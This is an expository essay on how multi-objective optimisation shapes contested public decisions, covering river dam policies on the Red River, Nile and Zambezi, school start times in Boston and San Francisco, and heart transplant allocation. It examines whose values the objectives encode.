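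Even flood protection involved a conflict. The policies that best prevented extreme floods did so by letting the river run moderately high for much of the monsoon, which puts pressure on the dikes for longer. A resident who fears a catastrophe and an engineer who maintains the dikes could want different policies, and they would not have had a choice if there had been only one flood objective.

Quinn and colleagues favour the worst-1-per-cent version, and the case for it on flood safety is strong. They leave decision-makers to judge whether the extra safety is worth the lost electricity. Their finding suggests that consulting people about objectives may not settle whose values count. Officials asked for caution and a flood committee suggested a severe penalty, but the formula built from their advice gave Hanoi less protection than the officials had intended. The group discovered this only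 because it tried more than one version.

*How should epistemic uncertainty in modelling water resources management problems shape evaluations* extends the approach to choices that look purely technical, such as how to model evaporation or whether to merge a region's reservoirs into one. It also reports that water companies typically hesitate to use such tools when deciding on releases, partly because they doubt that the optimisation represents the real world. Their hesitation seems reasonable given the Red River results.

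### The Nile and three governments

Vietnam's government can overrule its ministries, but when several states share a river, no official has the authority to choose a policy from the Pareto front for all of them.

Ethiopia inaugurated the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam on the Blue Nile in September 2025, after 14 years of construction. It regards the dam as essential for electricity and development. Egypt and Sudan, which lie downstream, want a binding agreement on how Ethiopia operates it. The three countries signed a declaration of principles in 2015, but their talks have not produced a lasting framework, according to ABC Color's *Egipto y Sudán rechazan las medidas unilaterales de Etiopía sobre el Nilo* (2026).

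Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management*, built a model of this river with four dams: Ethiopia's new one, Roseires and Sennar in Sudan, and Egypt's High Aswan Dam. A policy sets the release from each dam every month for 20 years, based on the month and the water stored behind all four. It has four objectives:

- Egypt's shortage of irrigation water
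- how reliably the water behind the High Aswan Dam stays above the minimum for generating power
- Sudan's shortage of irrigation water
- electricity from Ethiopia's new dam

The group built the model to test learning programs, and EMODPS beat all three they tried. They measured the range of outcomes that each program's policies dominate. The best learning program covered 68 per cent as much as EMODPS, and the other two covered about 10 per cent and 1 per cent. EMODPS also produced more policies per run, 327 on average against 51 for the next most productive program.

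The four objectives leave out some of what the three countries care about. Osika and colleagues note that Sudan, which first opposed the dam, now sees that it could regulate floods. No objective covers floods in Sudan, so the search would discard a policy that protected Khartoum if another did very slightly better on the four objectives. Egypt has two objectives and the other countries have one each. A simple average of the four scores, which is a natural way to look for a "balanced" policy, would therefore give Egypt extra weight, though a dominance ranking would not.

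Measuring shortages involves a more contentious choice. A shortage is the gap between the water a country receives and the water it is supposed to have, and someone has to decide how much it is supposed to have. If Egypt receives 50 units, it is 5 short when its demand is set at 55 and has no shortage when its demand is set at 48. In November 2026 Egypt and Sudan insisted on all their rights and uses under their 1959 agreement. Ethiopia was not a party to that agreement, and the headline of allAfrica's *Long After Ethiopia Completes GERD, Egypt, Sudan Invoke Nile Water Rights* (2026) hints at this by calling it "colonial-era". A modeller who sets demand at present use has largely accepted the downstream countries' position, probably without meaning to.

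Countries also disagree about who the parties are. The Nile matters to ten countries, according to Osika and colleagues, but ABC Color reports that Egypt and Sudan reject the involvement of any state besides themselves and Ethiopia. A model with only those three countries matches Egypt and Sudan's view of who should be heard.

### What changes without a single decision-maker

Castelletti, Cazzaniga and Giuliani (2020), in *Stability and equity in transboundary river basins*, point out that searching for a Pareto front tacitly assumes either a central planner or full cooperation. The Nile rule illustrates this, because every dam's release depends on the storage behind all four dams. Ethiopia would have to share its data, and each country would have to follow the rule even in a drought, when it would benefit most from breaking it.

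A country can also refuse to take part. In this invented example, higher numbers are better, and the first row shows what each country gets without an agreement.

| Policy | Upstream country | Downstream country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 70 | 40 | 110 |
| A | 90 | 35 | 125 |
| B | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| C | 65 | 75 | 140 |

None of A, B and C dominates another, so all three are on the front. A planner would probably choose C, which has the highest total and the most equal result. But only B leaves both countries better off than they are now, with no agreement, because the upstream country would be worse off under C and the downstream country would be worse off under A.

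The countries could still reach C if the benefits are measured in money and the downstream country pays the upstream one 15. They would then have 80 and 60, which is as good as B for one and better for the other. The front doesn't include this deal, because the search varies only the releases from dams.

The no-agreement row can also change. Ethiopia can now operate its dam without a treaty, so having no treaty is presumably more acceptable to it than in 2015. Changes in climate can alter the numbers too. When Castelletti and colleagues tested agreements designed for past conditions against simulated changes in climate and society, they found tipping points at which the agreements could fail.

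### Building fairness between states into the search

Some recent work puts fairness into the objectives themselves. Castelletti, Arnold and Giuliani (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness and Addressing Inequities through Operational Flexibility*, studied the Zambezi, where new dams in Zambia, Zimbabwe and Mozambique would double the basin's hydropower capacity. They measured how unequally the countries benefit with the Atkinson index, which the economist Anthony Atkinson designed for incomes. It starts from the equal amount per country that would be as good as the actual, unequal amounts y₁ to yₙ:

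equivalent = [(y₁^(1−ε) + … + yₙ^(1−ε)) / n]^(1/(1−ε))

The index is 1 minus this equivalent divided by the ordinary average. The number ε represents how much one dislikes inequality. When ε is 0, only the average matters, and as ε increases, the worst-off country counts for more. (When ε is exactly 1, the formula is undefined, and the geometric mean replaces it.) Suppose one policy gives two countries 80 and 20 units of power, and another gives them 45 each.

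| ε | Value of 80 and 20 | Value of 45 and 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 45 |
| 1 | 40 | 45 |
| 2 | 32 | 45 |

Anyone with an ε above 0.5 prefers the equal policy, even though it produces 10 per cent less power. Castelletti, Arnold and Giuliani (2024), writing earlier about the same research in *Bridging Transboundary Rivers*, describe generating policies for increasing degrees of inequality aversion. This is sensible because the countries can then see what they would give up at each degree before anyone has to defend a particular one.

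*Managing water more equitably without compromising efficiency* (2026), Politecnico di Milano's announcement of the group's article in *Nature Water*, reports that water on the Zambezi could be shared significantly more equitably with very limited losses in total hydropower. Part of the gain comes from coordinated dams adjusting their flows and storage as conditions change. However, the simulations assume full coordination, so they show what the three governments could achieve by cooperating, but not whether they would cooperate.

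According to the announcement, one advantage is that nobody has to set weights or rank the parties in advance. The formula treats all countries alike, but someone still has to decide what counts as a country's benefit. Equalising total generation, generation per person or progress from today's level would favour different countries. Even if states share the benefit equally, a village beside the dam may have no electricity.

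*Exploring Distributive Justice In Many-Objective Optimization*, another Delft thesis, applies three ideas of fairness to the Eastern Nile: utilitarianism, which aims for the largest total benefit; egalitarianism, which aims for equality; and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to gains for the worse off. It compares building each principle into the search with applying it afterwards to a finished front, which limits the choice to policies the search has kept.

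Even inequality can be measured in different ways. *Exploring distributive justice in water resource allocation*, a 2023 thesis on a reservoir on the Susquehanna, varies both the measure and how it is combined over time. If one farming district gets all the water in odd years and another gets it all in even years, their shares are equal over 20 years but as unequal as possible in any single year. An orchard farmer, whose trees would die in the first year without water, would insist on the yearly measure.

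### Whether to show negotiators a front

There is a good case for giving negotiators a Pareto front, because it removes proposals that are worse for everyone and may include ones that nobody had thought of. In *Groundbreaking new analytical framework can provide economic benefits for Nile countries*, Stafford announced research led by the University of Manchester that found ways to operate the new dam with greater economic benefits for Ethiopia, Sudan and Egypt than under a negotiated proposal. If that is right, the governments have been negotiating over a smaller total benefit than they could share.

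A front also lets each side see how much the others would lose if its demands were met, without having to reveal how it would trade one goal for another. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* describes planning in contested cases as a process of argument, in which even the definition of the problem emerges through debate. On this view, optimisation helps the parties learn about their trade-offs, and they may revise their objectives after seeing the results.

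The main objection is that whoever builds the model sets the agenda. On the Red River, a change in how floods were averaged moved every option towards electricity, and Quinn and colleagues warn that framing a problem can "wield an inadvertent influence of power on the outcome". On the Nile, the model builder decides how much water Egypt is supposed to have and whether Sudan's floods count, which are close to the questions the governments can't agree on. A delegation that distrusted the model could reasonably refuse to discuss its options.

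Some demands also don't allow the trade-offs that a front displays. In October 2026, Egypt's president called water security a "red line", according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Calls for Hydro-Diplomacy On Shared Rivers* (2026). In a search, a red line is a constraint, and if the modeller enters it as one, Ethiopia will see only policies that already meet Egypt's demand. If the modeller makes it an objective instead, the front will include policies that Egypt has said it won't discuss.

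The rival framings method could be a partial remedy. Each government could write its own objectives, including its own demand figures, and the modellers could run a search for each set. They would then score every policy on every government's objectives, just as Quinn and colleagues scored each policy on all four versions. A policy that scored well on all three governments' objectives would be hard to dismiss as one side's invention.

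Governments would not need equal resources to take part in the scoring. Evolving a set of policies took a supercomputer, but simulating 20 years under one finished policy takes seconds. Sudan's irrigation ministry, or an association of farmers along the Blue Nile, could test any published policy against an objective that the modellers left out. If the policy failed, they would still need someone with a supercomputer to search for a better one.

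## School start times in Boston and San Francisco: survey, board vote and protest

Boston's public school district asked families directly about changing school start times, whereas on the Red River ministries spoke for the farmers and households who depend on the water. The district surveyed parents and staff, held 17 meetings over 18 months, and worked with MIT researchers on a schedule whose aims included equity. In December 2017 the School Committee, appointed by the mayor, unanimously approved the change. The district withdrew the new times 16 days later, after thousands of people signed a petition against them.

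### A schedule left over from 1990

Boston's 125 public schools started at roughly 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30 so that one bus could serve up to three schools. The 1990 policy behind these times also required schools to rotate through the three slots every five years, which would have shared out the unpopular ones. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, report that the district never enforced the rotation and that most schools kept their 1990 times. Elementary pupils in wealthier neighbourhoods started later, with a correlation of 0.78 between household income and start time. Poorer high school students tended to start earlier than their peers.

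Any change to school start times affected the buses, which used more than a tenth of the district's $1 billion budget. Staff planned the routes by hand and found it very hard to estimate what new start times would cost. In 2017 the district held an open competition, the transportation challenge. Dimitris Bertsimas of MIT and two doctoral students, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, won it.

Their routing program needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for the hand-made routes. The district cautiously removed 50 buses in the first year, and the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. The team estimates the savings at almost $5 million a year. Law professor Ellen Goodman's essay *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) gives a range of $3 million to $5 million. The savings came from better routes alone, and the district kept those routes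 after it gave up on the new start times.

### Searching one schedule at a time

The team's start-time program uses local search, which improves a single schedule step by step and breeds no population. To estimate the effect on buses, it adds up a cost for pairs of schools:

bus cost = Σ c(S, t, S′, t′)

Here t is the start time of school S and t′ is the start time of school S′. The cost c is low if a bus can finish a trip for one school and then start one for the other with little waiting or empty driving.

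1. The program starts with any assignment of times to schools.
2. It picks a few schools at random and holds the times of all the others fixed.
3. It finds the best times for those few schools.
4. It repeats this with new random picks until nothing improves.

In tests on invented districts, changing one school at a time gave nearly the best possible result, as long as the program ran several times from different starting schedules. For Boston, the team found start times that would need only 450 buses.

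Besides running fewer buses, the district wanted high schools to start later, because teenagers' body clocks keep them awake at night, and elementary pupils to get home before dark. It also wanted to protect special education and medically fragile students, and to make the schedule fairer. How to weigh these aims was a policy choice, and the district used the program to compare many scenarios before proposing one.

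Accounts differ on how equity entered the calculation. According to The Regulatory Review, the district's guidelines called for a smaller gap between the start times of white and minority students. But the Boston broadcaster WGBH (2017) reported that Superintendent Tommy Chang told parents the new times were more racially balanced because race had not been a factor. *Incorporating Equity into the School Bus Scheduling Problem* (Banerjee and Smilowitz, 2019) describes the equity objective in the MIT model as reducing the variance in satisfaction across neighbourhoods or communities. All three accounts could be right if the program evened out satisfaction between neighbourhoods and officials checked the effect on racial groups afterwards. Variance is a risky measure by itself because making everyone equally unhappy also reduces it. If two neighbourhoods have satisfaction scores of 70 and 50,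 cutting both to 45 brings the variance to zero.

### What the survey measured

The survey drew thousands of answers, and the most popular start times were between 8 and 8:30. Giving everyone those times would be very expensive, since a bus can't serve three schools at once. The MIT team turned the answers into a preference score and plotted it against the number of buses. Even a slight improvement in the score was expensive. Families at the same school also disagreed. Officials cited the Murphy School in Dorchester as an example and said it was "mathematically impossible" to make everyone happy, according to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017).

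Bertsimas and colleagues found that schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates. Suppose two schools have 400 families each, and 30 per cent answer at one but 10 per cent at the other. A plain average of all 160 answers gives the first school three times the influence of the second. Giving each school equal weight would correct that, though the 40 families who answered at the second school might not be typical of it.

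### The vote and the sixteen days after it

The School Committee voted on 6 December 2017. The reform was the first since 1990 to cover the whole system. The abstract of *Optimizing schools’ start time and bus routes* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) calls it the first school start time reform in 30 years, but *Boston to Allow 10 Schools to Switch to Later Start Times* (Gewertz, 2007) reports an earlier unanimous vote that let ten high schools open later. The abstract, published 15 months after the withdrawal, also omits the withdrawal, though the team's longer version mentions that the times were under review at the request of parent groups.

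The new schedule changed the times of 105 of the 125 schools, or 84 per cent. The figures below come from the district, as reported by the press and The Regulatory Review.

| | Before | Under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary students starting after 8 a.m. | 27% | over 94% |
| Elementary students dismissed after 4 p.m. | 33% | 15% |
| White elementary students starting before 8 a.m. | 10% | just under half |
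| Black elementary students starting before 8 a.m. | 31% | just under half |
| Latino elementary students starting before 8 a.m. | 27% | just under half |
| White students of all ages starting between 8 and 9 a.m. | 39% | about 54%, as in other major groups |

Across all ages, the plan improved start times for every major racial group and made them almost equal. It also removed the racial gap among elementary students, but did so by giving every group more early starts. A Black elementary student's chance of starting before 8 a.m. rose from 31 per cent to nearly 50 per cent. The equal shares were a gain in fairness, as Chang said, but also a loss for most of the young children he was describing.

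According to the office of Michelle Wu, then president of the City Council, 17 elementary schools faced a change in start time of two hours or more. Some were to move from 9:30 to 7:15. Chang and committee members acknowledged that there was little research on how such early starts affect young children. Evidence on teenagers' sleep had given high schools a clear objective, but there was no comparable evidence for elementary schools.

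Opposition grew within days. An online petition had more than 5,300 signatures by 11 December (adamg, 2017, *Angry elementary-school parents to descend on School Committee meeting en masse*) and later nearly 9,000. On 13 December, about 200 opponents came to a committee meeting and more than 80 people signed up to speak. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, called the move "shameful". Five councillors asked the district to reconsider, and Wu said she would vote against the schools' budget if the plan went ahead.

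Chang first paused the plan and called ten more public meetings, then dropped the new times on 22 December. In a letter printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he wrote that the shifts had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

### Why the plan failed

One explanation is that well-placed families defended what they had. Joichi Ito of the MIT Media Lab first sided with the protesters and co-signed a newspaper article that blamed the city's political process for the result. Ito recalls in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that the MIT team then asked to meet him and showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all of them were white, in a school system where about 15 per cent of families are white. He came to think that the schedule was better for most people and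 that those who gained from it probably hadn't followed the issue as closely.

This helps explain how quickly the protest grew, but the NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights were not defending privileged start times. They objected that parents of color more often have lower-wage jobs with fixed hours and can't easily rearrange their day around a school that ends at 1:15 or 1:55. After-school care at one elementary school already cost $325 a month per child, about 15 per cent of the income of a family of four at the poverty line. At the committee meeting, Antonia Rodriguez, a single mother, said she couldn't afford after-school programs for her five children and asked who would pay. Equal start times can burden some families much more than others, but the plan's equity figures covered only the times.

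The uneven survey response probably explains less of the protest than the question the survey asked. If the uneven response had any effect, it tilted the preference score towards better-off families, who seem to have made up most of the protesters. A question about the ideal start time doesn't show how much a family would mind a particular change. A parent might name 8:30 as ideal but have arranged work and childcare around 9:30, and far prefer keeping that time to moving to 7:15.

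Ito also thinks that the potential gains sounded vague next to specific, personal losses. People often feel a loss more than a gain of the same size, but Boston is a poor test of this because the losses may have been larger. Extra sleep for a teenager is worth a lot, but having to provide two hours of unpaid childcare every afternoon is also a serious burden. The withdrawal hurt some families too. The teachers' union welcomed it, but noted that it would be hard news for schools that finished after 4:10 and for families who were happy about the later high school starts.

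The best-supported explanation is that the objectives gave too little weight to the size of the changes. Chang comes close to conceding this in the letter. Neither Chang nor Ito lists keeping schools near their old times among the aims, and without such a term the search would not favour a shift of 15 minutes over one of two hours. This would have been easy to alter. Wu wanted no school's start time to change by more than an hour a year, and Ito mentions that the team could have ruled out extreme cases such as a 1:30 dismissal. Goodman points out that more stability would have meant less equity. The old schedule favoured wealthier neighbourhoods, so a rule that keeps schools close to it preserves some of that advantage. A district could change start times in yearly steps, but families would then have to rearrange their lives more than once.

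The consultation might have revealed the gap if it had come at a different point. It reached about 10,000 students, family members and staff, according to The Regulatory Review, but it did not show families clearly how their own schedules would change or let them try out the model. Parents called the outreach underwhelming, according to the Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018). One mother told the committee, "you asked us what we wanted. And you went ahead with what you wanted". The Boston Globe later published a simulation in which readers could change the priorities and see the effects, and Ito thinks it would have been extremely useful from the start. Martin now holds a similar view. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) argues that the Boston attempt failed because stakeholders felt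 excluded.

If officials had shown a draft schedule in the spring, they would have had time to add a limit on changes and rerun the search, which took about half an hour. But the protest might only have come earlier. Goodman allows that too many families may have found the change unacceptable however officials explained it.

The committee's unanimous vote did little to protect the plan. Goodman describes it as a vote in principle, and most people in Boston could support later high school starts and a fairer schedule in principle. But nobody had voted on the 105 individual changes. Once families saw them, they complained to city councillors, whom they elect.

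When the district withdrew the plan, it gave up savings of as much as $15 million a year and kept the old gap in start times between white children and others. Nobody had recently approved the old start times either, but they stayed in place because keeping them required no decision.

### Limiting the worst change to any school

As in the land-use work, a good average can hide very bad results in a few places. An outside expert made this point to Fortune (2023) after trouble with school bus routes in Louisville, where the district had used AlphaRoute, a company that grew out of the Boston collaboration. The expert had not examined AlphaRoute's system. Banerjee and Smilowitz, at Northwestern University, made the result for the worst-off school part of the objective. They worked with an unnamed urban district that preferred small changes to start times and wanted them spread evenly.

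For each school n, let πₙ be the harm from its new start time, normally the number of minutes by which the time moves in either direction. Their basic version minimises

number of buses + φ × (largest πₙ)

where φ sets how much the worst change counts against an extra bus. A district can also fix the number of buses and minimise the largest change alone.

Under that rule, only the worst-off school counts. Suppose three plans move three schools by (50, 0, 0), (30, 30, 10) and (30, 15, 10) minutes. Minimising the total change selects the first plan. Minimising the largest change rules out that plan but leaves the other two tied at 30. Banerjee and Smilowitz therefore add a second stage that minimises the second-largest change, then the third-largest, and so on, which selects the third plan.

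They tested the rules on randomised examples with 15 schools, based on the partner district's data. Every method had to use the smallest possible number of buses. The table gives the average change in minutes, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Current start times | Buses only | Smallest total change | Worst school first, then the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 8:45 | 23.8 (12.6) | 19.8 (13.2) | 21.1 (11.8) |
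| All at 9:20 | 31.6 (26.4) | 24.5 (25.0) | 26.0 (24.4) |
| Split between 8:15, 8:45 and 9:20 | 29.7 (22.5) | 16.9 (18.7) | 19.2 (17.3) |

The fairer rule needs no extra buses here. Compared with minimising the total change, it raises the average change by one to two minutes, or 6 to 13 per cent, but the changes vary less and the largest ones are smaller. Both rules cause much less disruption than planning for buses alone, which suggests that a district can avoid a lot of disruption at no cost by including that goal in the program. More buses allow smaller changes still. With eight extra buses in the first case, minimising the total leaves many more schools' start times unchanged but moves a few by 30 or 35 minutes.

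These results are encouraging, but the examples are much milder than Boston. Schools could start only between 8:15 and 9:20, so no school could move by more than 65 minutes. The rule also gives a school of 100 students the same protection as a school of 1,000, and it doesn't account for what parents on hourly wages pay for childcare.

The definition of harm can be changed, as Banerjee and Smilowitz did in a further test with 30 schools. They counted moves in five-minute steps and, for moves to an earlier time, raised the count to the power 1.25. A school that opened half an hour later scored 6, and one that opened half an hour earlier scored 9.4. They also allow a school's current time to count as harmful, so that a bad slot isn't treated as the ideal. A district like Boston would need that option, because otherwise the rule would protect the late starts of wealthy neighbourhoods as firmly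 as any other school's current time.

### San Francisco: officials try out schedules

Delarue and Martin got another chance in December 2020, when the operations chief of San Francisco's schools asked for help. California had passed a law in 2019 requiring middle schools to start no earlier than 8:00 and high schools no earlier than 8:30. San Francisco's 133 schools had as many as 18 different start times among them.

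*Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, which they wrote with Zhen Lian, describes the project. In a talk of the same title, Lian called the underlying difficulty a chicken-and-egg problem. Policymakers understand the aims but can't solve the scheduling problem, while researchers can solve it but don't know the aims well enough.

In San Francisco, the team replaced its detailed bus model with a simpler approximation. According to an article by UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now works, the team could then produce a schedule in tens of seconds and aimed for "good enough" rather than the best. The program generated a few thousand reasonable schedules. Officials ticked the constraints they cared about in a Google spreadsheet and saw the best remaining options, without having to go back to the researchers with each new idea.

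By April 2021 the district had chosen three start times, 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. Many elementary schools near each other would finish at the same time so that their teachers could train together. Someone who knows schools is more likely to think of that aim than a routing expert is. The changes took effect that year, and the team reports that they save nearly $5.5 million a year.

Most accounts describe the people who used the spreadsheet as policymakers, but Drossman and colleagues also list parents and principals. Parents clearly did take part in a 2022 survey of about 27,000 parents and staff, a year after the new times took effect. UVA Darden reports that a majority of the elementary parents and staff surveyed seemed to approve. Majority approval can hide an unhappy group, so the question raised in Boston about who answers the survey applies here too.

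It's hard to say how much the interactive method contributed. The law had already settled the main argument by requiring later starts for older students. Classes were online in 2020–21, so families were rearranging their routines anyway, and Delarue calls this an opportunity to start with a clean slate. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a press release from the society that publishes the journal, presents the case as a breakthrough for school districts generally. The case can't establish that much, because San Francisco is one district and had a legal deadline and empty classrooms, neither of which Boston had.

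### Schedules by conversation

People using a spreadsheet still have to know which boxes to tick. Drossman and colleagues tested whether a language model could translate what people want into changes to the scheduling problem. One model acts as the optimisation expert. It discusses the schedule with a decision-maker in ordinary language, changes the scheduling problem accordingly, runs a solver and presents the result. If a parent says that dropping a child off before 8 is difficult, the model can forbid a 7:50 start for the child's school.

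The problem was a reduced version of San Francisco's, with 10 schools, 5,857 students and the same three start times. That gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible schedules. Other language models played the parents, principals and officials. Each had a hidden table of what its character valued and instructions to speak in character without revealing the numbers. Some characters were vague and others precise. Drossman and colleagues used simulated people, as some researchers on interactive search did, because a study with real people would be costly and hard to repeat.

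Over nearly 3,500 conversations, the characters reached their best possible schedule 65 per cent of the time. After a single exchange, they reached it 17 per cent of the time, even when they tried to explain everything at the start. When the expert was a general-purpose chatbot that wrote its own code, it sometimes made modelling errors that it did not detect. A version limited to four tested operations, such as fixing one school's time or changing the weight on stability, worked better, though the difference shrank with newer models.

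As with PASTEL, the result holds only for wishes on the researchers' list, which here covers the start times of particular schools, the largest number of students starting at once, and the average change. A parent worried mainly about the cost of after-school care could ask for a later start but not for cheaper care.

Each conversation also served only one character, and the score measured how well the final schedule suited that character. The characters never negotiated with each other. In Boston, families' wishes conflicted, and they would still conflict if every family had an excellent adviser. Spreading the load on the buses evenly requires about 1,950 of the 5,857 students to start at 7:50, so when a parent gets one school moved out of that slot, another school has to move into it.

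## Heart transplants: optimizing for a surveyed group's values

In the United States, far more people need heart transplants than there are donor hearts. Any rule for choosing among patients has to balance goals such as saving the person closest to death and giving the heart to someone who will live longer with it. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), at Carnegie Mellon University and the Medical University of South Carolina, studied this problem in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. They asked people how they would trade such goals against each other, averaged the answers and computed a policy for the average. The respondents were real people, unlike the simulated parents in the San Francisco test, and one policy had to serve them all.

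### Six results of a heart policy

The group settled on six objectives with the help of clinical experts. Each describes what a policy achieves across the whole system.

| Objective | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Life years gained | extra years a recipient is expected to live, compared with staying on the waiting list | 5 to 22 years |
| Waiting-list survival | share of patients without a transplant who are alive a year after joining the list | 50 to 100% |
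| Transplant rate | share of patients who get a heart within a year | 40 to 100% |
| Rate for poorer communities | share of patients from economically distressed areas who get a heart | 20 to 80% |
| Rate for hard-to-match patients | share of patients with blood type O, or with antibodies that rule out over half of donors, who get a heart | 20 to 80% |
| Distance | average miles a heart travels (fewer is better) | 0 to 1,000 miles |

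Participants could weigh these six against each other but had no way to add a seventh.

Earlier surveys on organ allocation typically asked which of two patients should come first, or which characteristics of a patient should count most. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that this confuses means with ends. Someone who wants fewer deaths on the waiting list may not know how much priority to give the sickest patients to achieve that. So in each of their questions, participants compare two complete sets of results. In one example, option B offers 0.7 more life years per heart than option A and 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but 55 fewer transplants a year for patients from poorer communities. Participants can choose A, B or "too close to call".

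### Fitting a function to each person

As in PASTEL, the model of each person is a weighted sum. Here it combines the six results, each rescaled to range from 0 to 1. The weights are never negative, and they add up to 1.

The program starts with every possible set of weights and discards those that conflict with the person's answers. Suppose there were only two objectives, life years and waiting-list survival, with weights w and 1 − w. The first choice is between a gain of 0.2 in life years and a gain of 0.2 in survival, which are equally good if w is 0.5. If the person picks life years, w must be above 0.5. The next choice is between a gain of 0.1 in life years and a gain of 0.3 in survival, which are equally good if w is 0.75. If the person now picks survival, w must be between 0.5 and 0.75.

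With six objectives, the program asks up to 30 questions of this kind. If the weights are still too uncertain, a second stage generates millions of candidates, has the person rank a small sample of them by pairwise comparison, and uses the ranking to rule out many of the others. If the person answers consistently, the result is guaranteed to be close to their true weights. In simulations with noisy answers, the combined method had 30 per cent less error than another method that used about as many questions.

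The real participants answered about 40 questions on average, and the number ranged from 17 to 74.

### Merging 26 people into one function

The group shared the survey with members of academic communities that the paper doesn't name. Twenty-six people finished it. The group excluded another 22, who stopped after about eight questions on average. Of those who finished, 14 had a doctorate, 16 were 35 or younger, and 15 lived in the north-eastern United States. None is listed as Black. The paper gives no count of patients, donors' relatives or transplant doctors.

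Zilberstein and colleagues merged the individual functions by averaging their weights. They point out that maximising the mean function also maximises the participants' average utility, and that other rules are possible, including some that give more protection to people who lose out. The economist John Harsanyi famously argued for adding up utilities, but the sum means little unless different people's utility scales are comparable.

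The way each person's weights are scaled can change the result. The paper's appendix scales them so that their squares add up to 1, and mentions the alternative of making the weights themselves add up to 1. Suppose one participant cares only about life years and another cares equally about all six objectives. If each person's weights add up to 1, life years get 58 per cent of the merged weight. If the squares add up to 1, they get 41 per cent, because the second person then has a larger total weight than the first.

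### Computing a policy for the merged function

The group used integer programming, rather than evolution, to find the policy. This method finds the best combination of yes-or-no decisions under fixed rules, and here each decision is whether a particular heart goes to a particular patient. In a simulation on historical records of US donors and patients, the program chose the allocation with the highest merged utility for January to March 2019. It was given data in advance on every donor and patient who would appear in that period.

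That knowledge isn't available to any real policy, so the group trained a neural network to imitate those choices. When a heart arrives, the network calculates an adjustment for each eligible patient, which is added to the patient's predicted gain in life years. The heart goes to the patient with the highest total. For instance, a patient who is hard to match might get a positive adjustment if the hindsight program tended to favour such patients.

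Zilberstein and colleagues stress that any other optimiser could replace this one. An evolutionary search could use the merged function as its fitness function.

They tested the policy on data from April to December 2019, which were not used to train the network. They compared it with the rules then in force, a "greedy" policy that always picks the patient predicted to gain the most life years, and the best allocation in hindsight.

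| | Average weight | Existing rules | Greedy | New policy | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Waiting-list survival | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant rate | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Rate for poorer communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Rate for hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
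| Miles per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the best utility | | 66% | 92% | 95% | 100% |

The last row is the competitive ratio, a policy's utility divided by that of the best allocation in hindsight. The new policy beats the existing rules on every objective except distance, where it is 20 per cent worse, so it doesn't dominate them in the strict sense.

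### Near-optimal for the merged function

The paper supports two claims to very different degrees: that the policy is nearly the best possible for the merged function, and that this function expresses human values, as the title puts it, or what American society wants from heart allocation.

The evidence for near-optimality is good within the simulation, but the ratios are less informative than they look because they depend on where each scale has its zero. The weights and ranges in the two tables, which count life years from 5 and waiting-list survival from 50 per cent, reproduce the reported utilities to within 0.001. If distance were counted from 1,000 miles and every other objective from zero, with the trade-offs unchanged, the existing rules would score 85 per cent, the greedy policy 97 per cent and the new policy 98 per cent. Wherever the zeros are set, the new policy closes about 84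 per cent of the gap between the existing rules and the best allocation, and the greedy policy closes about 77 per cent.

About nine-tenths of the gain over the existing rules comes from life years, the objective whose measurement is most doubtful. The simulation has to estimate how long patients would have lived with hearts they never received, using a statistical model fitted to records from 1987 to 2022. The greedy and new policies both use these estimates to choose patients and then appear to be scored on them, so, like RHEA's policies, they could benefit from the model's mistakes. The existing rules don't use the estimates, so they don't have this advantage. The 2019 test period also falls within the years used to fit the model.

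### How far the function represents anyone else

The weights fit the participants fairly well. After the survey, each person answered ten more randomly chosen questions, and their fitted function agreed with 75.8 per cent of the answers. Leaving out "too close to call" answers raises this to 80 per cent. The paper also reports 93.6 per cent agreement if the function may be wrong by up to 0.1, but that allowance is generous because the new policy and the greedy one differ by only 0.011.

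Thirteen participants had explained some of their choices in writing. Zilberstein and colleagues gave three language models these explanations and the participants' earlier answers, and asked the models to predict the answers to the final questions. The best attempt was right 79.2 per cent of the time and the weighted sum 82.3 per cent, a difference of four answers out of 130. This mainly suggests that the weighted sum loses little accuracy by being simple.

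All of this came from a single survey. The researchers report no repeat test on another day, so it is unclear how stable the weights are.

The participants also disagreed. Their weights on waiting-list survival averaged 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Their weights on hard-to-match patients averaged 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16. A spread that large is possible only if at least one person gave these patients about a third of the total weight while many gave them little, so the average may not describe anyone's view well.

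With 26 people, the average weight on life years would be uncertain by about 0.07 either way even if the sample were random. It wasn't, and a larger sample recruited the same way would still consist mostly of highly educated people. The 22 who left could also differ from those who stayed. They may have been bored or found it distasteful to trade deaths against miles, and that distaste would itself be a view about allocation.

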